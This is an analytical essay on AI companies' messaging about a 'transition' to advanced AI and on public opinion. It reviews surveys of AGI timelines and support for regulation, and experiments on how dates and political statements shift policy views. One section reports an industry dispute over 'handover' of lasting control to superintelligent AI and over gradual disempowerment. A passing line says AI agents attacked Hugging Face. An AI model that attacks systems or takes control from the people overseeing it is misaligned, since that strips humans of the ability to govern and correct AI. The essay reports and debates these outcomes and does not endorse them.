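Fortune (2026) found that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win large companies as customers, because many of its measures against catastrophe also make its models more reliable and easier to control. In late 2025, businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*. This is good evidence that safety work helps Anthropic commercially, but weaker evidence that warnings do, because a bank that wants a reliable model has no obvious reason to value a prediction of human extinction.

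Blaze Media's *The laws freaked-out AI founders want won't save us from tech slavery* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Sacks was in open conflict with Anthropic over state laws, but such a strategy could work. If a law costs every developer $5 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $100 million loses 5%, and a company with $10 billion loses 0.05%. If the law applies only to the largest developers, though, Anthropic has to pay and the start-up doesn't. Whether the accusation is right therefore depends on what Anthropic lobbies for in each bill, not on how alarming its essays are.

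**Authority.** O'Sullivan thinks that warnings of extinction make the builders seem indispensable. This seems to me the most plausible of the three, but a warning helps AI companies only if it still supports building AI. An example is the argument that AI is dangerous and nobody can stop it, so careful people should build it first. MIRI, which sells no models, argues that everybody should stop because AI is dangerous, and that doesn't help AI companies.

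The tone of a message is therefore a poor guide to whose interest it serves. Amodei's January 2026 essay was far more alarming than Altman's, but both assumed the technology would arrive.

Another problem with explaining a company's statements by motive is that, if reassurance and warnings both serve the company, nothing it says could count against the explanation. Suppose nine in ten sincere companies would warn of catastrophe, and six in ten companies that cared only about profit would do the same. Someone who starts with even odds between sincerity and profit should then be only 60% confident that a company is sincere after hearing it give a warning. Costly acts are more informative. If half of the sincere companies would give up an important customer over a matter of principle, but only one in ten of the others would, seeing a company do so should move the same person from even odds to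 about 83%.

Anthropic may have done something of this kind. Amodei says he risked the company's future by refusing to let existing models run autonomous weapons, even under threat of legal sanctions. This is his own account, and a refusal can also win admirers, so it doesn't prove he is sincere. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports a suspicion in Silicon Valley that he exaggerates the risks to help his business, along with his reply that the concerns are genuine. Teslo, who is very critical of the people building AI, also thinks they believe what they say.

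### The quarrel over "doomerism"

People who agree that AI could kill everyone still disagree about how to describe the risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is certain and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had become the loudest, and had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this led to a political backlash that made sensible measures harder to pass.

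Amodei has also been called a doomer, and he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that this makes him "very angry". He says he wants the benefits of AI quickly partly because his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei is at his weakest when criticising people more worried than he is, and sometimes attacks "a clear strawman". Mowshowitz reads Amodei's essay as telling people that AI might kill everyone, but that they should be careful not to take this too seriously, say it too plainly or ask for anything too demanding. He still welcomed Amodei's effort to alert people.

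Amodei seems to confuse how likely someone thinks a disaster is with how they talk about it. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will probably collapse isn't a fanatic for saying so, and closing the bridge isn't extreme if she is right. Someone may put the risk from AI very high after careful analysis, as MIRI's staff believe they have done, and calling their view religious excess doesn't answer the analysis. Amodei could still be right that certain language puts people off even when it is true, but neither he nor Mowshowitz has tested how audiences respond.

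The dispute also affects how clearly the word "transition" communicates risk. If plain talk of extinction counts as doomerism, speakers who want to remain respectable have to use milder terms, and "a difficult transition" is one of the few left. Listeners then can't tell whether a speaker expects some years of unemployment or thinks everyone might die.

### A transition to what?

Saying that humanity must navigate the transition to superintelligence leaves out what life will be like afterwards. In November 2026, people in the industry began to argue publicly about one possible outcome, which they call handover, in which AI systems are given lasting control over major decisions about humanity's future.

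Teslo made the charge on 11 November in *Handing over humanity* (2026). She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. A man who builds AI at one of the large companies told her he didn't prefer such rule but could see no other option "once we achieve superintelligence, which we cannot stop at this point". His greatest fear was that everyone would die.

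He reaches his conclusion by elimination. He rules out stopping, and apparently also rules out people staying in charge of something far more capable than they are, which leaves handover or death. Anyone who thinks governments could stop the development of superintelligence has a third option, so his conclusion depends mostly on the premise that superintelligence is inevitable.

Teslo found few concrete descriptions of how handover would go, though Scott Alexander has sketched several. In the one she thinks he favours, people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. She doubts anyone could ever establish that the AI is fully aligned, and she doesn't see when most of humanity would have consented to the handover.

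Two weeks later Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The sources compared this to self-driving cars, saying it makes little sense for people to insist on driving once statistics show that the car drives more safely. Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, who had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". In 2024 he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. He had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

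Amodei replied on X the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it makes better and faster decisions than democracy, and that the answer to them "applies word for word against governance by AI". Even if AI governed better, he argued, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He distinguished governing the world from doing specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favours automating tasks in many cases, but with limits where AI builds AI, and perhaps delays where too many people would lose their jobs at once.

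Amodei's disavowal is clear and fits his published case for democratic control, but not everyone accepts it. An AFP report in The Straits Times said that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. This is only partly right, because he did answer criticism of his remarks about autonomous weapons, and the distinction between tasks and government probably covers the remark about life-critical cases. It covers less easily the economy he imagined in 2024, which he offered only as one possibility, because deciding how a society shares out its income is about as close to governing as a task can get. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

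Everyone in this dispute also has a commercial interest in what they say. Handover is very unpopular with the public, so the head of a newly listed company would probably disown it whatever he believed, and his competitors gain by attributing it to him. Altman objected that telling people they will lose all control over the future in exchange for a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch". He phrased this as a point about marketing, though his objection may be moral. Amodei in turn accused some chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

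No one knows how many researchers favour handover. According to Williams, Teslo puts it at 30% to 40% of the AI safety community and higher inside the companies. Williams himself calls the view mainstream among effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that it was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles. These are three people's impressions, not survey results. It is also unclear who counts as favouring handover. The man who told Teslo that handover was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative, could count as a supporter or as an opponent who has given up. Ball similarly said that people who hold the view don't always think it good.

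Amodei's distinction between tasks and government may be hard to maintain in practice. An official might have to approve 1,000 AI recommendations a day on benefits, permits or hospital beds. Spending thirty seconds on each would take more than eight hours, so she would end up approving nearly all of them unread while formally remaining in charge. Teslo uses the researchers' term "gradual disempowerment" for this kind of slow loss of control, which could happen without a single dramatic decision.

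Amodei writes that some decisions about how far automation goes will fall to society and others to governments, companies or individual consumers, and he doesn't think any one body should make them all. That is more democratic than leaving them to a few laboratories. But if thousands of people each hand over one task for a sensible reason, the combined result could be a handover that hardly any of them wanted, even if the transition looked smooth throughout.

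## What do people expect and want before they hear any message?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and that their government does too little to regulate it. An experiment on the "smooth transition" message therefore starts with people who already want more governance. It is much less clear when the public expects advanced AI to arrive. The typical date people give for AGI, or something close to it, ranges from 2025 to never, depending on the survey.

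### Expected dates

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. They meant machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of the report they published in 2019, the median respondent saw a 54% chance by 2028. When they fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, the average reached 50% in 2026. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2016, with a stricter definition, had forecast a 50% chance by 2061.

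The public put a 50% chance on machines doing almost all paid work better than the median person by 2026. This hasn't happened, partly because much of that work is physical, so the date was probably too early. But the forecast also left a 50% chance that it would take longer.

An American survey from 2023 produced even earlier dates. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In one wave, 1,099 adults guessed how many years away several kinds of AI were. They could also answer that a kind of AI already existed or never would. Excluding those who answered "never", the median was two years for the first AGI and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The order is odd, because AGI is roughly another name for human-level AI. The survey didn't define AGI, so many people were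 probably guessing what the term meant as well as the date.

In 2024, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza asked 1,026 Swedes whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans (*When Will AI Transform Society?*, 2025). Only 28.4% thought this would ever happen, the lowest figure for any of the six developments in the survey, while 82.6% expected major medical breakthroughs and 40.9% expected a major rise in unemployment.

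The most recent figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

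The institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. In 2018 the American public's forecasts had been decades earlier than the experts', but on this question the public's median was seven years later. The public also expected AI to manage only three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but METR published a measurement slightly above that before the survey closed.

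| Survey | Who answered | What would arrive | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 2,000 US adults, 2018 | Machines better than the median person at almost all economic tasks | 50% chance by 2026 |
| Anthis and colleagues | 1,099 US adults, 2023 | AGI, without a definition | Two years, leaving out "never" |
| Anthis and colleagues | The same adults | Superintelligence | Five years, leaving out "never" |
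| Fors Connolly and colleagues | 1,026 Swedes, 2024 | Machines as good as people at all types of jobs | 28% expect it ever |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The public, 2026 | AI that reliably does eight-hour software tasks | 2037 |

### Why the dates differ so much

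Part of the gap between Sweden and the United States comes from how researchers count people who say AGI will never arrive. The AIMS medians exclude them, while the Swedish percentages include them. Suppose three people in a group of ten expect AGI in 5, 10 and 30 years respectively, and the other seven say "never". The median of the three dates is ten years, but the median of all ten answers is "never". The experts' estimate of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the year by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived to roughly 2057.

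The answers that a survey offers also affect its results. In another wave of the AIMS survey, only 10% said that AI would never be sentient (able to have good and bad experiences) when the question asked for a number of years. When the question was whether AI could ever be sentient, and "not sure" was an option, 24% said no and 38% weren't sure. So some of the dates in such surveys probably come from people who would rather have said they didn't know.

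Definitions explain much of the remaining difference between forecasts. If AI outperforms professionals in 97 of 100 office occupations in 2035, it might already do "almost all" economically relevant office tasks, but it would fail a test that requires every occupation. Under that test, a single occupation can delay the date by years. In 2023, AI researchers similarly gave dates decades apart for two similar milestones.

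The phrase "all types of jobs" probably had a similar effect in Sweden, because it includes nursing and roofing. More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job (28.4%). These answers are consistent only if a machine could escape human control without being able to do every job, which is at least possible.

Laypeople may pay less attention to definitions than specialists do. Zhang and Dafoe's main survey asked about AI that beats the median person at almost every task. Their 2017 pilot asked about programs as capable as an average human, which sounds like an easier standard, but respondents didn't expect them sooner. The median estimate of the chance within ten years was 44% in the pilot and 54% in the main survey. The pilot used a different sample, so the comparison is rough.

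Another reason for caution is that people don't seem to hold these expectations very firmly. In 2023 the typical American guess for AGI was 2025. But in March 2026 a slight majority of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anyone who had expected AGI by 2025 should have said it was developing more slowly.

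This complicates any test of a message about timelines. A text that puts AGI at 2030 would give an earlier date than most of the Swedes expected, but a later one than the typical American in the 2023 survey expected. Unless researchers first ask people when they expect AGI, they can't tell whether the text gave them an earlier date, a later one or the one they already expected.

### Support for regulation

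Opinion on governance is more consistent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026, in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by another pollster, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

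In answering any of these questions, people can say that safety is important without having to give anything up for it. Researchers therefore sometimes use a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between whole packages. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

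Each person saw two proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. For example, one might aim to strengthen people's safety, with national rules written by the government, and the other to strengthen innovation, with international rules written by technology firms. The respondent picked one, rated both from 1 to 7, and then did the same for eight more pairs. A computer chose the features at random, so across thousands of pairs the safety and innovation proposals were similar in every other respect. If people chose the safety proposals more often, the aim must have been the reason.

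People chose proposals aimed at safety more often than proposals with other aims, by 12 percentage points (about 56% to 44%). Their actual preference is somewhat stronger, because both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 61% of the time. Respondents also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large.

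A direct question gives a much more one-sided result. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 80% of American voters put protecting the public interest first and 19% chose innovation. "The public interest" is broader and more appealing than "safety against AI harms", which may explain some of the difference. Participants in the experiment also had two other features to consider, and nearly 40% of participants failed a demanding attention check. Careless answers pull a result towards 50%, though those who passed had only slightly stronger preferences. Most people probably prefer safety, but many will accept less of it in exchange for something else they want.

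The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weakest in India and China, where it was not statistically significant. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. Fox News found American voters split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate with other countries. Support for an international body with power over AI development, which several texts about the transition propose, is therefore weakest in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

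All of this concerns AI in general or in particular uses. Few surveys ask about superintelligence, and the most detailed comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI and published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Its survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

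The wording favours the institute's position, since it's hard to object to waiting until something is safe. But the AIMS survey had already found in 2023 that 62.9% would support a ban on AGI smarter than humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want AI stopped completely. That is consistent with both findings, because CBS asked about AI as a whole, and a person can use a chatbot while opposing superintelligence.

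The Future of Life Institute's survey also comes closest to the "smooth transition" message. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to be developed "quickly with minimal safeguards", which is nearly the opposite of a managed transition. In the AIMS survey, however, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, and 47.9% in the same wave agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one person in twenty agreed with both statements. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and others may not have thought about the matter before.

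Wording can change the level of support without changing which side has the majority. In the AIMS survey, support for the six-month pause was 69.1% when the question gave the case for it and 65.9% when the question was worded from the critics' point of view. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* and concluded that larger differences between polls often come from the terms they use or the period they ask about. They also found that people who want regulation often doubt that anyone can do it well. In one British survey, 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

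### Retraining or a guaranteed job

People who want the government to act can still disagree about what it should do, and the public and the experts disagree on economic policy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described six policies to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Retraining for displaced workers was popular with every group, with support from 71.8% of the economists and 78.5% of the public.

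The public and the economists disagreed most about a federal job guarantee, which would give any adult who wanted one a job paying at least $15 an hour. It had the support of 57.1% of the public but only 13.7% of the economists, although the economists predicted that it would raise labour force participation more than any of the other policies. A basic income of $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% tax on goods and services, had the support of 47.9% of the public and 37.4% of the economists. The public was also much more likely to support taxing heavy users of electricity for AI (55.2% against 30.5%).

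These members of the public had more time and patience than most people, since the survey took eight hours on average and the researchers paid them $30 or $40 for it. They were also better informed than respondents to an ordinary poll, because they had read how each policy would work and who would pay for it.

The economists' preferences suit a gradual transition, in which a clerk has two years to learn another trade before AI takes over that one too. Several of the economists doubted that labour policies could keep up if AI progressed rapidly. OpenAI's April 2026 statement that incremental policy would not be enough was closer to the public's preferences than to the economists'. A message about a smooth transition might therefore make retraining look sufficient without changing overall support for government action. Asking people only whether they want "more regulation" would not reveal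 such a change.

### How much room a message has

When support is already high, a message can't raise it much. This is called a ceiling effect, and it can make a reassurance look more powerful than a warning when it isn't. Suppose ten people rate their support for regulation from 1 to 7, and four answer 7 and six answer 5. A warning that would move everyone up one point can move only the six who answered 5, so the average rises by 0.6. A reassurance of the same strength moves all ten down one point, so the average falls by 1.

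Average support for regulation still has some room to rise. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, mean agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 out of 7, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. Among Americans, the 65% who say the government does too little could in principle become 100%. But the remaining 35% include people with settled reasons for opposing regulation. Among Americans who expect AI's effects to be very negative, 83% already say "too little", so a warning could raise support in that group only a little.

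Support has more room to fall, but probably not without limit. Even among the 7% of Americans who expect AI's impact to be very positive, 43% told the Annenberg pollsters that the government does too little. If a company could make everyone that optimistic, and if optimism explained the whole difference, support would fall from 65% to 43%. That would be a large political change, but no message is likely to come close to producing it. Optimists also differ from pessimists in other ways, such as party, so optimism probably explains only part of the gap.

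A message can also change how strongly people hold a view. In the Fox News poll, 40% of voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation and 37% called it very urgent. A warning could move a quarter of the voters from "very" to "extremely" without changing the combined 77%. It could also change priorities, so that someone who has always supported regulation starts to vote on it. Anyone who tests messages about timelines or risk needs to measure support, strength of opinion and priority separately, or make people choose between goals, as a conjoint experiment does. Otherwise, a finding of "no effect on support" may only mean that most people already agreed before they saw the message.

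### What polls can't say about the companies' influence

Almost everyone who answers these polls has already heard some message about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and some of that must have come from the companies. A poll reflects everything people have heard, so it can't isolate the effect of Altman's essays or Amodei's warnings, or show what people would think if the companies had said nothing.

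Comparing surveys over time doesn't solve the problem. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 48.9% said AI development was too fast, and in an October 2026 survey 64% did. In between, several chief executives called for a slowdown, but AI agents also attacked Hugging Face, more workers began to fear for their jobs, and AI became far more capable. The two surveys also offered different answer options. In 2023 people could say they weren't sure, and 18.6% did. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no comprehensive, long-running survey of American attitudes to AI that would allow a cleaner comparison.

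Americans already gave early dates for human-level AI in 2018, before ChatGPT and before OpenAI began to write about a gradual transition. The company's later statements therefore can't have created those expectations, though they may have reinforced them.

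## Does telling people that advanced AI is near change what they want done?

Telling Americans that AI will threaten their jobs within a few years, rather than decades from now, doesn't seem to change what they want the government to do. The main evidence is an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They varied when the change would come but not how smooth it sounded, so they tested only one part of the "smooth transition" message. Political statements that argue for a policy have had more effect than dates, though the effect apparently didn't last long.

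### Three dates and a control group

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs, with the year given as 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. They also read that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace many kinds of workers, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The control group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and said which policies they supported.

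According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's article in *The Journal of Politics*, as given in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines for advanced AI generally did not make people more concerned about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a timeline were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

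UC Merced's own news story, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), seems to contradict itself. According to one passage, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but according to another, only the 2060 message significantly raised worry. The most likely explanation is that all three messages raised worry a little compared with no message, but only the 2060 group's increase was statistically significant.

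Suppose, with invented results, that a warning about AI and jobs raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations when it gave the date 2060, by 0.09 when it gave 2030 and by 0.08 when it gave 2026. With about 610 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two groups is roughly 0.11 standard deviations either way, so of the three effects only the one for 2060 would be significant, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.24. The combined effect of 0.10 would also be significant, because an average over 1,830 readers is more precise. But the 2060 and 2026 effects would differ by only 0.05, which could easily be chance. These results would justify saying that the warning raises worry slightly, but not that a distant date worries people more than a near one, and they would give no support to the opposite claim.

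The policy result is also too imprecise to rule out a small effect. If half of the control group supported a policy, the interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 5.6 percentage points either way. Telling people that advanced AI is near therefore probably didn't raise support by ten points, but it could have raised it by three, which would be too small a change to detect.

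The policies were also mostly ways of coping with unemployment. Limits on automation come closest to AI governance, but they restrict how employers use AI more than how companies develop it. Someone indifferent to a basic income might still want independent safety tests if she thought superintelligence was four years away.

### Why a near date was supposed to matter

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think more abstractly about things that feel more distant. Something can be distant because it is far away in time or space, happens to other people, or is unlikely to happen. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about love and well-dressed people, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get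 there from the hotel.

Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a reader given the date 2060 will think of automation as a general trend, while a reader given 2026 will think of her own job and mortgage. That should worry her more, and the worry should make her want protection, though this last step is the least certain. The theory also implies that people think about near events in practical terms, so she might wonder how a basic income could be ready in two years.

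The first step is now in doubt as well. Calderon and colleagues at 78 laboratories tested the theory on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions.

 

Calderon and colleagues repeated a well-known 1998 experiment in the part of their study about time, which 2,941 people completed. The original experiment found that people think much more abstractly about the distant future than about the near future, with a difference of 0.92 standard deviations. The repeat found a difference of 0.08, with an interval from just above zero to 0.16. At 0.92, a random person thinking about the distant future would give more abstract answers than a random person thinking about the near future about 74% of the time. At 0.08, this falls to 52%, where 50% would mean no difference.

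The participants' average age was under 22, and the laboratories measured only how abstractly they thought, not their worry or policy views. A near date could still affect those views or that worry in some other way. But if dates hardly change how concretely people think, their small effect on policy support isn't surprising.

### Disbelief or settled beliefs

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 message may have stood out because people didn't believe the near dates, but they didn't test how credible readers found the forecasts. Many Americans were already giving very early dates for AGI in 2023, so a near date can't have seemed absurd to everyone, although expecting AGI soon is different from expecting to lose a job to it.

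Disbelief doesn't explain the 2060 result very well either. For people who had expected AI to take their jobs by 2035, a forecast of 2060 was good news, yet worry in that group rose. The reminder that AI threatens jobs at all may have mattered more than the year given.

Menon and Zhang put more weight on settled beliefs. They call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn" because even readers of the near dates barely changed their own estimates of when jobs would disappear. If becoming convinced of a near date made a person 20 percentage points more likely to support a basic income, but the message convinced only one reader in ten, average support would rise by two points, which a study of this size would probably miss. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what a short message can do than about what would happen if people came to expect advanced AI soon.

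Zhang had reported a similar result in 2022 in *No Rage Against the Machines: Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences*. But beliefs about automation can change. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs, and their concerns fell. Responses depended on what people had believed about the future of work. Most had seen automation as a major threat to employment in general, though only a quarter worried about their own prospects, so the information contradicted what many of them believed.

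Repeating Menon and Zhang's experiment now would help decide between the two explanations. Their participants answered before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, before OpenAI declared an "AGI era" and before Hassabis moved his forecast to 2028 or 2029. Telling people that advanced AI is four years away should have more effect today than it did in 2024 if disbelief was the obstacle, and about as little effect as before if people's beliefs are settled.

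### A politician's statement does more than a date

The text in Menon and Zhang's experiment may also have been too short to change anyone's mind. That explanation is less likely because three paragraphs were enough to change what people wanted from politicians in a larger experiment. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician about automation and AI, and a control group read no statement.

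The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers so that the transition would be fair and just. A balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition about AI. The table shows the change from the control group, in percentage points.

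| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as an argument | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

As Battiston and colleagues describe the three statements, only the pessimistic one promised a transition, and it raised demand for intervention most. This doesn't show that the language of transition makes people want more government, because the statement also predicted job losses, and either could have caused the increase. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the word "transition" always reassures people, since a transition that somebody has to make fair can be a reason to act.

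These statements probably worked better than Menon and Zhang's dates because they connected the forecast to a policy. A reader who learns that AI will threaten jobs in 2030 still has to work out what, if anything, the government should do, whereas the politician told participants what it should do. Participants also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they read it more carefully than most people read the news. Some may then have repeated its arguments without being convinced, which would inflate the figures for job losses in particular.

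The effects were less clear for specific policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, though the evidence for regulation was borderline. So the optimistic statement made people a little less likely to want politicians to intervene but, if anything, a little more likely to choose some of the interventions on a list. A poll with only one of these questions would misrepresent the statement's effect.

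Stronger demand for intervention did not lead to more activism either. The pessimistic statement barely changed willingness to sign a petition, and the other two reduced it. Only around 3% of all participants signed one of the petitions the researchers had posted on Change.org.

Participants' estimates of the risk to their own jobs did not differ significantly between the groups, so the statements didn't work by making people afraid for their jobs. Battiston and colleagues conclude that people were thinking about society as a whole. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, worry rose but policy preferences stayed the same. Together, the two experiments suggest that personal worry is neither necessary nor sufficient for wanting the government to act.

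The results also count against the strongest version of the claim about settled beliefs, because people responded most to the statement that contradicted their existing view. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. But when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. With roughly 750 people in each group, they would probably have detected the original nine-point gap between those who read the optimistic statement and those who read the pessimistic one, but they could have missed a gap of three or four points. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened between the two surveys and may have obscured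 any remaining effect.

The study is a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. It also didn't vary dates, so it can't show whether a near date would have made the politician's statement more persuasive.

### Making a distant risk personal

A stronger test of whether closeness matters would make people feel a risk in their own lives instead of telling them what year to expect it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with a program that helps people write a story about themselves. The experiments used AI as the writing tool and studied other risks, so they provide no direct evidence about attitudes to advanced AI.

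A participant first describes her circumstances. The program writes the opening of a story in which an event disrupts her life, and she continues it for six or seven minutes while the program offers short suggestions she can accept or ignore. In an experiment with 1,007 people, the event was a 14-month wait for a specialist doctor after cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

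The program made both risks feel closer than the expert's stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Part of this difference may come from how closeness was measured. Someone who has just spent six minutes describing how funding cuts delayed her treatment will find it hard to say that she can't imagine their effect on her. But the expert's stories were also about the subject, and they had a smaller effect.

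The program clearly changed policy attitudes in only one case. On satellites, it increased support for protective measures by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, enough to move an average person to about the 71st percentile of the comparison group. On science funding, the increase was 0.16 standard deviations, with an interval starting at zero, and there was no significant difference from people who wrote about something unrelated. A risk can therefore feel much closer to people while their policy views barely change, as Menon and Zhang's result would suggest.

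Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose because people already had firmer opinions about science funding than about satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's views on it. The program did change attitudes among people who knew little about science funding, by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but had almost no effect on the rest. This explanation is plausible but not proven, partly because the two experiments also used different questions to measure attitudes.

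If they are right, messages about advanced AI should have little effect on general questions about which people have already made up their minds, such as whether the government does too little to regulate AI. The messages might have much more effect on support for unfamiliar proposals, such as capability thresholds or licences for the largest models, but participants in these experiments were not asked about such proposals.

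Some participants commented that the 14-month wait helped them picture the problem, but others rejected the whole story because they thought the figure was exaggerated. A forecast with an exact date, such as AGI in 2028, could fail for the same reason. But implausible details didn't always prevent an effect. Participants complained about them more in the satellite experiment, where attitudes changed most. Some people also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Similarly, a worker who vividly imagines losing her job to AI might decide to retrain as a nurse without thinking about what the law should say.

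### Varying the date and the smoothness together

The effect of a near date may depend on what else the message contains. People told that AGI will arrive by 2030 and that the change will be gradual and well managed could relax, while people given the same date and warned that nobody is in control could demand a law. If half the readers of a near date assumed a smooth change and half assumed the opposite, their reactions might cancel out, and the date would appear to have no effect.

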